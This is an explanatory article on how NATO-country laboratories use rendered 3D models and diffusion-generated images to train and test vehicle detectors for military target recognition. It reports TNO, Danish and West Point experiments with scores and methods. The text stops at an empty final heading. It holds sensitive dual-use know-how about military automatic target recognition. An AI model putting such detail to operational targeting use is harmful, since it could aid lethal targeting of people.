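# Simulation and synthetic data for training and verifying military machine learning in NATO countries

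## Why NATO countries simulate data for military machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance of 32 North American and European states, want to use it to find vehicles in video and mines in sonar recordings, steer unmanned vehicles and help staffs plan operations. The part of such a system produced by training is its learned component. The system may also contain a lot of hand-written code for navigation or radio, but the learned component is the part whose quality depends on data.

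Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. For example, a detector on a reconnaissance vehicle takes in a camera image and outputs rectangles around the armoured vehicles it finds, each with a label ("battle tank", "howitzer") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers train the detector on thousands of images in which someone has already marked every vehicle. A training program adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its rectangles agree with the marks. Images of real vehicles taken by real cameras are measured data. NATO countries do not have enough of them, so their laboratories make synthetic data, which are images, radar returns or sonar echoes produced by a physics simulation, a graphics engine or a generative model rather than recorded by a sensor.

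### Why recordings are scarce

Real military data are hard to obtain, largely because of secrecy. A recording of a country's own tank would show an opponent how the tank looks to a sensor, and a recording of the opponent's tank would reveal how close the country's sensor got. ComplexDiscovery's *The War on Data*, a text about a 2021 survey that Gray and Ertan wrote for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says that military data tend to be highly classified and that there may be too few of them to train a system properly.

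A laboratory can photograph its own army's vehicles with some planning and a few permits, but it cannot arrange to photograph an adversary's. Recording more data does not help much either. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) note in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, a survey with experiments from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that sonar operators can supply large volumes of data, but nearly all of it contains no relevant threats.

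Even a good collection of sensor data becomes outdated. A vehicle's signature, the pattern it leaves in a sensor's data, changes when its crew repaints, camouflages or upgrades it, and an army may also change how it uses the vehicle. The same problem arises when a familiar vehicle operates in unfamiliar terrain. Heslinga and colleagues write that a large dataset may not represent the next mission.

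Field trials could fill some of these gaps, but they are expensive. Photographing fifteen vehicle types from eight directions, at four distances, in four seasons and with three kinds of camouflage would mean covering 5,760 combinations, even without including rain. Each combination needs crews, fuel and a range, and someone then has to label the vehicles by hand. The TNO researchers, who also had fifteen vehicle types to recognise, collected 449 real test images from the internet.

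For the same reason, developers often use stand-ins for real targets. *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), an overview of NATO research between 2010 and 2021, describes a sonar classifier trained on recordings from two sea trials. The recordings were real measurements, but the target was an echo repeater, a device that answers a sonar pulse with an imitation of a target's echo. The classifier then reduced false alarms in data from a third trial in other waters. The overview also reports a permanent shortage of training data for radar, partly because, according to one project it summarises, every scene a radar faces has its own signals, geometry and set of targets.

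Data are scarcer for planning tools than for any sensor, because nobody has recordings of a future war. For their experiment on mission planning, Heslinga and colleagues used the log of one Dutch exercise, in which soldiers fought over a training village with lasers instead of ammunition. They call it one of the few cases in which data on a whole mission exist.

### Three ways of making synthetic data

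A physics simulation starts from natural laws. To produce a thermal image of a tank, the program takes the shape and materials of the hull, calculates how much the sun and engine warm each plate, computes how much infrared each plate emits and how much of it the air absorbs, and adds the camera's blur and noise. This is slow and needs specialists. It also needs inputs such as the temperature of the engine deck after an hour's driving, and someone has to guess any that haven't been measured.

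Graphics engines come from games and film. A designer places a three-dimensional model of a tank in a landscape, adds a surface texture and a light source, and takes pictures with a virtual camera. The pictures have to look right, and the computer has to produce them quickly. Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, appears often in the military work that Heslinga and colleagues survey. Physics simulations and graphics engines can both label their data automatically. The file that places the model in the scene also contains its exact position, so the program can draw a rectangle around the tank without a human annotator, who might make mistakes.

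Generative models, by contrast, are neural networks trained on large numbers of existing images to produce new ones. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from recorded ones, and each improves in response to the other. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Generative models can make whole scenes, paste an object into a photograph, or convert one kind of image into another. For example, Vo and colleagues, cited by Heslinga and colleagues, turned colour images into synthetic infrared ones. Because these models work only from the statistics of earlier images, nothing guarantees that a tank they draw will have the right number of road wheels. They also have little to go by when drawing a new vehicle that was absent from their training images.

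In practice, people mix real and simulated data by inserting simulated targets into measured backgrounds or adding a few real photographs to a large rendered set. For planning tools, the simulator moves simulated soldiers across a map and records what happens to them, rather than producing images.

### Fidelity, variation and the sim-to-real gap

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the real quantities that matter for its purpose. It is different from detail. An artist may model every bolt on a tank but get the shadow beneath it wrong, and at two kilometres, where the tank is a few dozen pixels wide, the shadow probably matters more. Heslinga and colleagues also separate the two, arguing that an abstract model with hardly any detail has high fidelity if its behaviour is realistic. They also describe fidelity statistically, as the distance between the distributions of simulated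 and measured data, but concede that the literature has not settled how to measure it. Some candidate measures compare the images directly. Others, like the Fréchet inception distance, run both sets through a neural network and compare the statistics of the resulting features.

Variation is how many properties of the simulated scene change from sample to sample, and how widely. For the tank, these might be heading, distance, paint, background, and nearby objects. Some are easy to change. Turning the tank takes one number in a script, while a new camouflage pattern takes much more work. A simulator can have high fidelity and no variation, such as a perfect copy of one tank on one afternoon, or low fidelity and wide variation. Designers who use domain randomisation deliberately choose the latter. They vary scenes very widely, even unrealistically, with purple tanks or impossible lighting, in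 the hope that real scenes will fall within the range that training covered.

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a component trained or tested in simulation meets the real world. For one detector and one scoring method it is a subtraction:

gap = score on simulated test images − score on measured test images

If a detector scores 0.9 on new rendered images of tanks and 0.5 on photographs, the gap in its scores is 0.4. Heslinga and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the two sets of data. Some differences between the images don't affect the detector's output, but performance suffers when the images differ in something the output depends on. Neural networks are prone to shortcuts. If every rendered tank happens to have a slightly sharper edge than its background, a detector can score very well on rendered tanks by finding sharp edges.

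### How detectors get their scores

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the accuracy of both labels and locations. To check a location, the scoring program compares the detector's rectangle with one a person drew, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If two rectangles of equal size are offset sideways by a third of their width, they share two thirds of a width and cover four thirds, which gives 0.5, a common threshold for a hit.

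The program then sorts the detector's rectangles by confidence and goes down the list. At each hit it notes the precision, meaning the share of rectangles so far that were hits. Say the test images contain three tanks and the list runs hit, false alarm, hit, with the third tank never found. Precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, and the missed tank counts as 0. The average precision for tanks is then

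(1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.56

and the mean of such figures over all the classes of vehicle is the mAP. For a sense of scale, TNO's detector for fifteen types of vehicle, trained on rendered images alone, reached about 0.34 on real photographs, and its makers judged that too low for practical use.

When a classifier only has to separate targets from clutter, researchers tend to plot its performance as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The classifier gives each object a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more targets but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of targets caught against the share of clutter wrongly reported, for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good classifier's curve climbs steeply towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC)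 summarises it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when clutter is common. On a stretch of seabed with ten mines and 10,000 harmless objects, a rate of one per cent would send divers to 100 harmless objects.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on it

Engineers can evaluate a detector reliably even if its simulated training set is poor, as long as they test it on real photographs. If the rendered tanks in the training set are all clean because nobody thought of mud, the engineers will see the detector miss muddy tanks in the photographs and can add mud to the training set.

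Now suppose that the test images come from the same renderer. Neither the training images nor the test images contain mud, so the detector scores very well and first encounters a muddy tank in the field. A simulated test therefore needs much stronger evidence behind it than a simulated training set, because a real test exposes bad training data, while a bad simulated test can hide faults, especially those that the simulator and the detector share. Adding more simulated test images does not solve this. A hundred thousand of them would establish the detector's score on rendered images to within a fraction of a per cent, but would not show how far that score differs from its score on real images. *The War on Data* raises the same concern that simulated data may misrepresent the world, particularly for safety-critical systems.

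The argument justifies looser standards for training data only if the model is then tested on real data. In electronic warfare or mission planning, where measured data hardly exist, a flaw in the training data may go undetected too. Training and testing also compete for the few real data available, since a photograph used for training can't serve as an independent test. A laboratory with thirty pictures of a new tank has to decide which to train on and which to keep for testing.

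Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system or simulation meets its specification. For the renderer, this could mean confirming that the virtual sun is at the angle in the settings and that each rectangle encloses its tank. For the detector, it could mean confirming that it finds the required nine tanks in ten in an agreed set of images. Validation checks that the system or simulation is good enough for its intended use in the real world, such as warning a crew about tanks at the edge of a wood in November. A renderer that meets its specification can still fail validation, for example because it doesn't reproduce mud realistically. Validation is always for a particular use, so images that are good enough for training may be far from good enough for testing. Granak and colleagues list adapted forms of verification and validation among the open problems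 for AI in military simulation.

Test programmes also report coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that they have tested. For example, four seasons, three distances and two kinds of camouflage make 24 conditions, so a programme that has tested 18 of them has 75 per cent coverage. How far high coverage in simulation can be relied on in the field depends on which conditions people chose to list and how realistically the simulation reproduces each one.

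### Who does the work

The nations do most of this research themselves. The Netherlands has the laboratory TNO, Sweden has its Defence Research Agency (FOI), and Britain has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Dstl also sponsors any British organisation that wants to join NATO's research, according to its *UK involvement in NATO science and technology activities*. France's arms procurement agency, the DGA, has its own technical centres, and the United States Army, Navy and Air Force each maintain a research laboratory.

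NATO mainly pools these bodies' contributions through its Science and Technology Organization (STO). By NATO's count, the STO had more than 6,000 active scientists in 2023 and over 300 projects a year. Other organizations employ nearly all of these scientists. The STO gives no grants, according to the Czech military technical institute, Vojenský technický ústav (2026). Joining a project is free, but NATO pays participants' costs only in exceptional cases. The STO has one laboratory of its own, the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in Italy, which works for paying customers and built the sonar classifier with the echo repeater.

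For most of the period covered here, six panels and one group ran the joint programme, including the panels for sensors and for vehicles and the NATO Modelling and Simulation Group. The basic unit is the research task group, a team from several nations that works on one subject, normally for three years and often after a feasibility study of about a year. The letters in its number identify its parent body, so MSG-189, a task group on AI in simulation, belongs to the Modelling and Simulation Group. On 1 July 2026 the STO reorganised the panels into committees and renamed most of them, though the list that Vojenský technický ústav circulated still uses the old letters in its project numbers. Most of the reports are marked "NATO Unclassified" but are not public, and readers need an STO login to see them. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what the national laboratories publish at conferences.

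The Modelling and Simulation Group developed around training people. In the decade that Granak and colleagues review, it and the panel for human factors worked on automatic tutors, virtual environments for exercises and models of human behaviour. The group's own symposium, workshop and task group from those years all dealt with human behaviour, so that simulated people would act plausibly to trainees. This work used artificial intelligence to improve simulation. The review mentions using simulation to produce data for artificial intelligence only in passing, in a remark that deep learning had struggled to imitate opponents for lack of good data about them and that generating such data was a promising line of research.

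That older purpose remains. In *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*, Magnuson (2026) reported in June that NATO had just used AI for the first time, on a small scale, to help organise one of its major exercises. But the group's newest projects have a different focus. Of those on the Czech list for 2026, one concerns generative AI for modelling and simulation and another concerns AI support throughout the life of a simulation, both with start dates in September. A third, under way since May, is a feasibility study of how simulation can support the development of uncrewed and autonomous systems.

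## Recognising military vehicles with computer-rendered training images

Colour photographs are probably the easiest sensor data to imitate, because film and game studios have already built the tools. The Dutch laboratory TNO trains vehicle detectors on images rendered with these tools and then tests the detectors on real photographs, which can show how useful rendered images are for training.

### From a 3D model to a labelled picture

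The Dutch Ministry of Defence supplied TNO with three-dimensional models of the vehicles. An engineer loads a model into Blender, a free program for modelling and rendering, and picks a 360-degree photograph of a real landscape. Blender wraps the photograph around a distant sphere with the vehicle inside. The photograph has a high dynamic range, meaning it stores many more levels of brightness than an ordinary one, so Blender can also use it as the light source. If the sun is low on the left of the photograph, it lights the left side of the vehicle.

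A script then picks new settings for every picture. It chooses one of 100 panoramas, places the virtual camera 10 to 100 metres from the vehicle (more often near than far), turns the vehicle to any heading and tilts it slightly, as uneven ground would. It also picks a paint scheme and a vehicle subtype. Half of the pictures show the standard configuration and half a random one. Blender renders the picture and saves the vehicle's outline as its label.

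This is quick, but the landscape is only an image on a distant sphere, so its bushes can't appear in front of the tank or its mud stick to the tracks.

### Four vehicles, one kind of variation at a time

In *The effect of simulation variety on a deep learning-based military vehicle detector*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) tested which of these settings matter. They chose four vehicles that are easy to tell apart: the Fennek scout car, the Boxer personnel carrier, the Panzerhaubitze 2000 howitzer and a DAF truck. They rendered 800 images of each, varying every setting as widely as the script allowed. They then used the images to train Mask R-CNN, a detector that draws both an outline and a rectangle around each object. It had already learned to detect everyday objects from a public photo collection.

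The detector reached an mAP of 0.76 on real photographs, although TNO's training set contained no photographs of the four vehicles. This mAP is an average over several overlap thresholds, most of them stricter than the 0.5 used in the earlier worked example. At 0.5 alone, the mAP was 0.95.

The researchers then went back and cut one kind of variation at a time, training a new detector after each cut.

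| Property | Full variation | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Panoramas | 100 | 4 |
| Distance to camera | 10 to 100 m | 3 fixed distances |
| Heading | any | 4 fixed headings |
| Pitch and roll | small random tilt | none |
| Paint schemes | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Configuration | half standard, half random | standard only |
| Subtypes | up to 7 | 1 |
| Images per class | 800 | 100 |

Every cut lowered the score. The team repeated each experiment three times with freshly rendered images, and the results were similar except when it kept only one subtype per vehicle. Those scores varied more, probably because some of the 3D models were better than others.

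The experiment supports the claim that all of these properties matter, but it is much weaker evidence for how they rank, because some were cut more severely than others. The number of background panoramas fell from 100 to four, while the number of paint schemes fell only from three to one. Heslinga and colleagues add in their survey that each property improves the detector only up to a point.

### Fifteen vehicles and a handful of photographs

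Four dissimilar vehicles are easy to tell apart. In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) increased the number to fifteen, including three howitzers, four personnel carriers and four vehicles that they class as battle tanks. The list mixes Western types such as the Leopard and the M1 Abrams with Russian ones such as the T-90 and the BTR-80. The team again rendered 800 images per class, 12,000 in all, and collected 959 photographs from the internet. They set aside 449 of the photographs for testing and 150 for validation during development, which left 24 per class for training.

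With rendered images alone, Mask R-CNN now scored 0.338, which the researchers judged too low for practical use. They then added photographs, first two per class, then eight, then 24. At two per class, the thirty photographs would seldom have appeared in training if simply mixed with 12,000 renders, so the researchers made each batch half real and half rendered. Each photograph then appeared 400 times for every pass through the renders, with random changes of crop, colour and scale. In preliminary trials, this had worked better than training on renders first and photographs afterwards.

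They also rendered a second set of 12,000 images with low variation, combining all the cuts in the table above except those to the number of subtypes and images. They ran everything again with a second detector, Grounding DINO, which is a foundation model, meaning one trained on a very large and general body of data (here images with text) so that others could adapt it to their own tasks.

| Training images | Mask R-CNN (mAP) | Grounding DINO (mAP) |
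|---|---|---|
| Rendered, low variation | 0.192 | 0.233 |
| Rendered, full variation | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| 2 photographs per class | 0.272 | 0.237 |
| 2 photographs + low variation | 0.406 | 0.445 |
| 2 photographs + full variation | 0.559 | 0.529 |
| 8 photographs per class | 0.554 | 0.640 |
| 8 photographs + low variation | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| 8 photographs + full variation | 0.691 | 0.802 |
| 24 photographs per class | 0.722 | 0.856 |
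| 24 photographs + low variation | 0.721 | 0.884 |
| 24 photographs + full variation | 0.762 | 0.901 |

Adding thirty photographs, two for each vehicle, to the rendered training images raised Mask R-CNN's score from 0.338 to 0.559. Training on the photographs alone gave 0.272, so the two sources were complementary.

In the table, Mask R-CNN trained on eight photographs per class and no renders scored 0.554, practically the same as with two photographs per class plus 12,000 renders. Adding the renders therefore helped Mask R-CNN about as much as adding six photographs of each vehicle, and for Grounding DINO it was equivalent to fewer than six. An army that wants a detector for its own Leopards should therefore photograph them. Rendering makes more sense for a vehicle when only two photographs are available and it may not be possible to get more.

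When photographs were very scarce, low-variation renders helped somewhat, but much less than full-variation renders did. With 24 photographs per class, the low-variation renders had no measurable effect on Mask R-CNN, while the full-variation renders still raised its score by 0.04. Both sets had the same number of images, so the difference comes from how much the images varied.

Grounding DINO was well ahead of the older Mask R-CNN with eight or more photographs, partly because it drew more accurate rectangles, but it was no better with two. The researchers suggest that so large a model needs more examples, that better wording of the class names might have helped it, or that Mask R-CNN benefited from the hand-checked outlines it received in addition to rectangles. They didn't test any of these explanations. The result still counts against the idea that a big pre-trained model makes simulation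 unnecessary, because Grounding DINO needed the renders most when photographs were scarce, as they often are for military users.

An average over fifteen classes can also hide poor results for individual vehicles. Mask R-CNN recognised 3 per cent of the Leopards after training on two photographs per class, and 26 per cent when the full set of renders was added, which is still too few to be useful to a gunner. For the Finnish Patria, the figure rose from 8 to 37 per cent. Most of the remaining confusion was between vehicles that look alike, such as the Patria and the German Fuchs, both wheeled personnel carriers. Results for single classes also depended on which two photographs the detector was trained on. When the researchers used a different pair, it favoured different vehicles.

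### Why a few photographs help so much

There are several explanations, with different practical consequences. A laboratory should pay for better 3D models if the current ones are at fault, but that won't help if the renderer leaves some telltale mark on its images.

Heslinga and colleagues favour the explanation that the renders lacked details a photograph contains, such as the exact shape of a hatch or a row of bolts. They take the jump in score as a strong indication of this. This explanation has the most support from military data. The detector did well on four dissimilar vehicles and badly on fifteen similar ones, as one would expect if small details were missing. TNO also found that the vehicles with the crudest 3D models tended to have the worst scores.

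Another possible explanation is shortcut learning. If the detector relies on sharp edges or some other by-product of rendering, a few photographs in each batch would discourage that reliance. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from TNO and Sweden's FOI, suggests this but cites no experiment that tests it directly. It does cite work showing that synthetic images tend to have less variation in fine texture than photographs, and that randomly disturbing this texture during training makes detectors transfer better to real images. Fine texture is therefore at least one measurable difference that a detector could learn to rely on.

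The review also suggests where in the network the trouble lies. A detector's early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and its late layers combine these into objects. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) compared a detector trained on real city scenes with one trained on synthetic scenes, measuring how similarly the two responded at each layer. They were most alike in the early layers and differed most in the head, the final part that outputs classes and rectangles. If the same holds for tanks, thirty photographs might be enough to correct the late layers, while relearning edges from scratch would take far more. However, the study used only city scenes, and it compared two finished detectors rather than following one as photographs were added to its training.

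Some of the gain may also come from how the photographs are framed. TNO took its training and test photographs from the same collection of internet images, so two photographs of a Boxer give the detector examples of how people who post such pictures tend to frame them, as well as of the vehicle itself. That part of the gain would disappear with images from a drone's camera.

Adding real photographs of vehicles other than the fifteen would be a fairly simple experiment and could separate some of these explanations. If the score rose almost as much, quirks of the renderer or the style of internet photographs would be the cause. If it barely rose, the cause would more likely be the missing details of the fifteen vehicles. Hofmeijer and colleagues list the question as open, two years after others at the same laboratory measured the effect.

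### Variation against realism

A laboratory with a limited budget has to choose between making its images more varied and making them more realistic. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that in several studies, variation did more than visual realism to help detectors trained on synthetic images work on real ones. Domain randomisation favours variation the most, because it doesn't try to reproduce any particular place faithfully.

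The two studies cited for this comparison, a 2018 paper on domain randomisation and a 2025 paper on industrial objects, are not about military vehicles. TNO's experiments fit the pattern only loosely, because its script produces only plausible scenes, in which the tanks have realistic paint, stand in real landscapes and lean by a few degrees. The experiments are good evidence that wide, believable variation helps, but they don't show whether implausible variation, such as purple tanks, would work better.

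They also kept the 3D models the same throughout, so they never compared variation with realism. *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) did change the models, and its results favour realism. The researchers had noticed that accuracy reached 85 per cent for some of the fifteen vehicles, while the detector never identified others correctly. Accuracy rose with the number of polygons, the small flat faces that make up a 3D model's surface. The T-90 tank model had 12,261 polygons and the M109 howitzer model only 625.

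The researchers thought the imbalance in detail between the models might be doing harm, so they simplified each model to about 1,000 polygons. This removed antennas and mirrors and reduced the T-90's smoke grenade launchers to a cube with a picture of launchers on it. Mask R-CNN's score fell from 0.349 to between 0.286 and 0.318, depending on the method, and Grounding DINO's also fell. Errors became more evenly spread, as vehicles with originally crude models gained some accuracy and those with originally detailed models lost more.

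The hypothesis failed, and the researchers concluded that improving the crude models would be better than simplifying the good ones. They also warned that polygon count may not be the decisive factor, since texture quality or the accuracy of the model could matter more. That caution seems right, because a model with 12,000 polygons has usually been made with more care in other ways too. However, simplifying the models did lower the scores, so detail has some effect of its own.

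In this study, the team used 400 images per class, half as many as in the main fifteen-class experiment. With the original 3D models, Mask R-CNN scored 0.349, compared with 0.338 in the main experiment. Doubling the number of images does not seem to have improved the score.

These findings are compatible because finding a vehicle and identifying its type require different things. To find a vehicle in an unfamiliar landscape, a detector has to ignore the background, light and viewing angle, which it learns to do from varied training images. To tell a Fuchs from a Patria, it needs the features that distinguish them, and adding more panoramas can't supply features missing from the 3D model. For a fine-grained detector, realism probably matters only in a few parts of the vehicle, although the term usually refers to how convincing the whole picture looks.

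Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that varying the training images more widely does not guarantee that they cover the conditions of deployment, because it is hard to anticipate which variations will occur. A script can only vary what its programmer has thought of. TNO's script varies heading and paint, for example, but no setting will produce a steel cage that the enemy has welded over the turret. The reviewers think that some real-world variation may be impossible to predict, in which case the gap between synthetic and real images will never close completely.

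### Later tests in the Netherlands, Denmark and the United States

In 2026, TNO used the same 449 test photographs to evaluate a newer detector, RF-DETR. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) focuses on images from generative models, but it also reports results from training on rendered images for comparison. Training on renders alone gave an mAP of 0.242. Training on eight photographs per class gave 0.574, and adding renders raised this to 0.713. With 24 photographs per class, the mAP was 0.771 without renders and 0.818 with them. As in 2024, renders helped when added to photographs but were not sufficient by themselves, even with the newer detector.

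That comparison somewhat disadvantages the renders, because the team used only 150 per class. It also overstates how well detectors trained on few photographs would perform in practice, because the researchers used ten more photographs per class to choose which version of each detector to keep. A laboratory with only eight photographs of a vehicle could not do this.

Systematic, a Danish software company with defence customers, ran a more independent test. *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen, 2026) describes the company's own pipeline, built with ten vehicle models. It improves on TNO's in one way, by placing the vehicle on three-dimensional terrain with trees and boulders. The program turns the turret, measures the ground at 25 points under the hull, tilts the vehicle to match, and rejects slopes steeper than 30 degrees.

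The team had 420 real photographs and rendered 420 images to go with them. It trained RF-DETR on the photographs, or on a fraction of them, with and without the renders, and tested it on 320 other photographs. Its main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the vehicles present that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Real photographs in training | F1 without renders | F1 with renders |
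|---|---|---|
| 21 | 32% | 57% |
| 42 | 35% | 53% |
| 105 | 70% | 80% |
| 210 | 64% | 69% |
| 420 | 76% | 65% |

Adding the renders to 21 photographs doubled recall from about 20 to 41 per cent without reducing precision. Berndt's *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce*, the company's own account of the work, calls this "close to a free lunch". With all 420 photographs, the renders did more harm than good, cutting recall from 64 to 48 per cent while raising precision from 93 to 97 per cent.

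TNO saw no such reversal, even though its largest training set had a similar number of photographs, 360. The choice of score may explain part of the difference. F1 depends on a single confidence threshold, so a detector that assigns lower confidence scores will miss more vehicles at that threshold even if it still ranks them correctly. In that case, one would expect higher precision and lower recall. The mAP is less sensitive to this because it uses the whole ranked list. Chance may also have played a part. Without renders, the Danish detector did worse with 210 photographs than with 105, which suggests that differences of several points can arise by chance. The team also trained a detector on renders alone but left its result out of the comparison, where it would have been useful.

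For *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), Felter, Sustaita and Starling at the United States Military Academy at West Point took 1,254 pictures of tanks from 25 video clips rendered in the game engine Unreal. They had recorded ten of the clips in their own scenes and found the other 15 on YouTube. They added the pictures to 508 real images, mostly drone pictures from the war in Ukraine. Their detector had only one class to find, so the look-alike problem did not arise. Adding synthetic images improved the score by roughly 10 per cent, but training on them alone worked poorly. Mixing the two kinds worked best, and training on synthetic images first and real ones second was nearly as good. Training on synthetic images last brought no significant gain, and the researchers suppose that the detector drifted away from what it had learned about real tanks.

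Three laboratories in three NATO countries therefore agree that rendered images help when photographs are scarce but do not replace photographs. The only evidence on whether rendered images can do harm when photographs are plentiful is one Danish result.

### What the test photographs leave out

All of these scores come from real photographs, but the photographs don't represent what a military sensor records. The examples TNO prints from its internet collection are credited to sources such as the US Army and a Dutch defence photography site. Published pictures of tanks are usually taken from close up, in decent light, with the whole vehicle in the frame. Fokkinga and colleagues acknowledge that the set consists mostly of close-up views, which makes the vehicle easy to locate, and that smaller and more distant vehicles are probably more relevant to military users. In 2024 Heslinga and colleagues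 had already left distance, better camouflage and bad weather to future research.

An mAP of 0.9 on these test photographs also doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm when no target is in view, for example over a barn. TNO collected every photograph because it showed one of the fifteen vehicles. The set has no pictures of empty fields, and none chosen because they show a tractor or a type of tank that isn't on the list. A camera on a reconnaissance vehicle records such scenes for most of the day.

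## Training images from generative models and from the war in Ukraine

Developers now have two sources of training images besides rendered 3D models. Image generators can draw a vehicle after training on a few photographs of it, and Ukraine has begun to let allied companies train their software on footage from its war with Russia.

### How a diffusion model makes a training image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program takes an image and mixes random noise into it. In one common form,

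noisy image = √(1 − b) × image + √b × noise

where b runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and has to predict the noise. The program compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. To make a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts to be noise at each step. Every run starts from different noise and so gives a different picture.

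The network also receives a caption with each training image, so a user can later steer it with a text prompt. Most current models work on a compressed version of the image, which a second network then expands. This saves a lot of computing but can lose fine detail.

*Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI* (2025), a review by Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues from TNO and two partners, describes three uses of generative models for producing military training data. The most ambitious is to generate the whole image from a prompt. A general-purpose model can't do this well for military vehicles. Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from collections of two to five billion captioned web images, few of which showed such vehicles. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on pictures of the vehicle they want.

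One fine-tuning method, DreamBooth, changes all of the model's internal numbers and leaves a full-sized copy for every vehicle. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It leaves each original table of numbers W as it was and learns a small correction, the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so the correction holds only 192,000.

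The second use is inpainting, in which the model redraws part of an existing image. An engineer can mark an area in a photograph of a valley and have the model put a tank there. The engineer can also keep a real tank and have the model generate the background, so the tank's details are genuine. The reviewers cite Wang and colleagues, who inserted several classes of object into infrared images of naval scenes.

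Finally, a model can translate an image to a different condition or sensor, for example by adding snow to a summer scene or converting a colour photograph to infrared. The layout stays the same, so the original labels still apply. However, a colour photograph doesn't record temperature, so the infrared version may not show correctly whether a tank's engine was warm.

The reviewers called the visual results promising, but only some of the studies they covered had tested whether the images improved a detector.

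### Fifteen generators for fifteen vehicles

TNO ran such a test in 2026. Fokkinga and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a separate version of FLUX, a commercial diffusion model, for each of the laboratory's fifteen vehicle classes, first with eight real photographs per class and then with 24. A vision-language model wrote a two-sentence caption for each photograph, covering the vehicle, viewpoint, terrain and weather. Each version trained for 2,000 steps on one picture at a time, so with eight photographs it used each one 250 times.

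To get more varied scenes, the team had GPT-4 write new captions in the style of the old ones. The fine-tuned models turned these into 150 images per class.

Unlike a renderer, a diffusion model doesn't output the vehicle's position in the image, so the team ran Grounding DINO on every image with the prompt "military vehicle" and kept the highest-confidence bounding box. They used the generator's name as the class label, so everything from the Boxer model was labelled a Boxer. Nobody drew boxes by hand, but the researchers looked them over and judged that they fitted well.

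They then trained RF-DETR on different mixtures and tested it on TNO's usual 449 photographs. The scores below are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 only, so they are somewhat higher than the study's averaged scores quoted earlier. The text after the table explains "guided" images.

| Training images | 8 photographs per class | 24 photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.629 | 0.831 |
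| Generated only | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Guided only | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Photographs + generated | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Photographs + guided | 0.760 | 0.882 |
| Photographs + rendered | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Photographs + rendered + generated | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| Photographs + rendered + guided | 0.827 | 0.893 |

Generated images added 0.08 to the score when the team had eight photographs per class and about 0.03 when it had 24. The same number of rendered images added more, 0.149 and 0.048 respectively. The researchers think that the renders cover shapes and viewpoints better, while the generated images add variety in appearance. That seems plausible, since FLUX learned these vehicles from the same few photographs as the detector and can't show the back of a howitzer correctly if no photograph does. It can put the howitzer in new light, dust and scenery, which it learned in its general training.

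Training on generated images alone gave a much higher score than training on renders alone, which scored 0.266, but the generators had already learned from real photographs and the renderer had not. With the same eight photographs, a laboratory could get 0.488 from generated images alone or 0.778 by training on the photographs and renders together.

The team made the guided images because FLUX did not always follow text prompts. When given a prompt for a Boxer in front three-quarter view, partly hidden behind boulders, it got both the viewpoint and the concealment wrong. It tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to the side. The team therefore added ControlNet, a module that makes the generator follow an outline. They rendered a 3D model in Blender, extracted its edges, and had FLUX fill in the paint, dust and landscape. They could also reuse the renderer's exact bounding boxes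 as labels.

Guidance raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05 with eight photographs, depending on what else was in the mixture. With 24, its effect was small and inconsistent, and for generated images alone it was slightly negative. FLUX tends to generate vehicles close up and from the front, which the researchers suspect suits the test photographs. If so, results on this test set understate the value of guidance for a drone or a reconnaissance vehicle, which views its targets from all sides.

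Models trained on eight photographs per class, plus renders and guided images, scored almost the same as models trained on 24 photographs without synthetic data. Needing fewer photographs is useful when a vehicle is rare, but this method requires a 3D model, an expense that generators were supposed to avoid, and a laboratory without one gets the 0.08.

Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences. The team trained each detector three times, and scores for the same mixture typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were few photographs. Adding unguided images to photographs and renders raised scores by about 0.01 at most. The three runs used the same selection of photographs, so the variation between them does not include the effect of choosing different ones.

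### When generated images replace real ones

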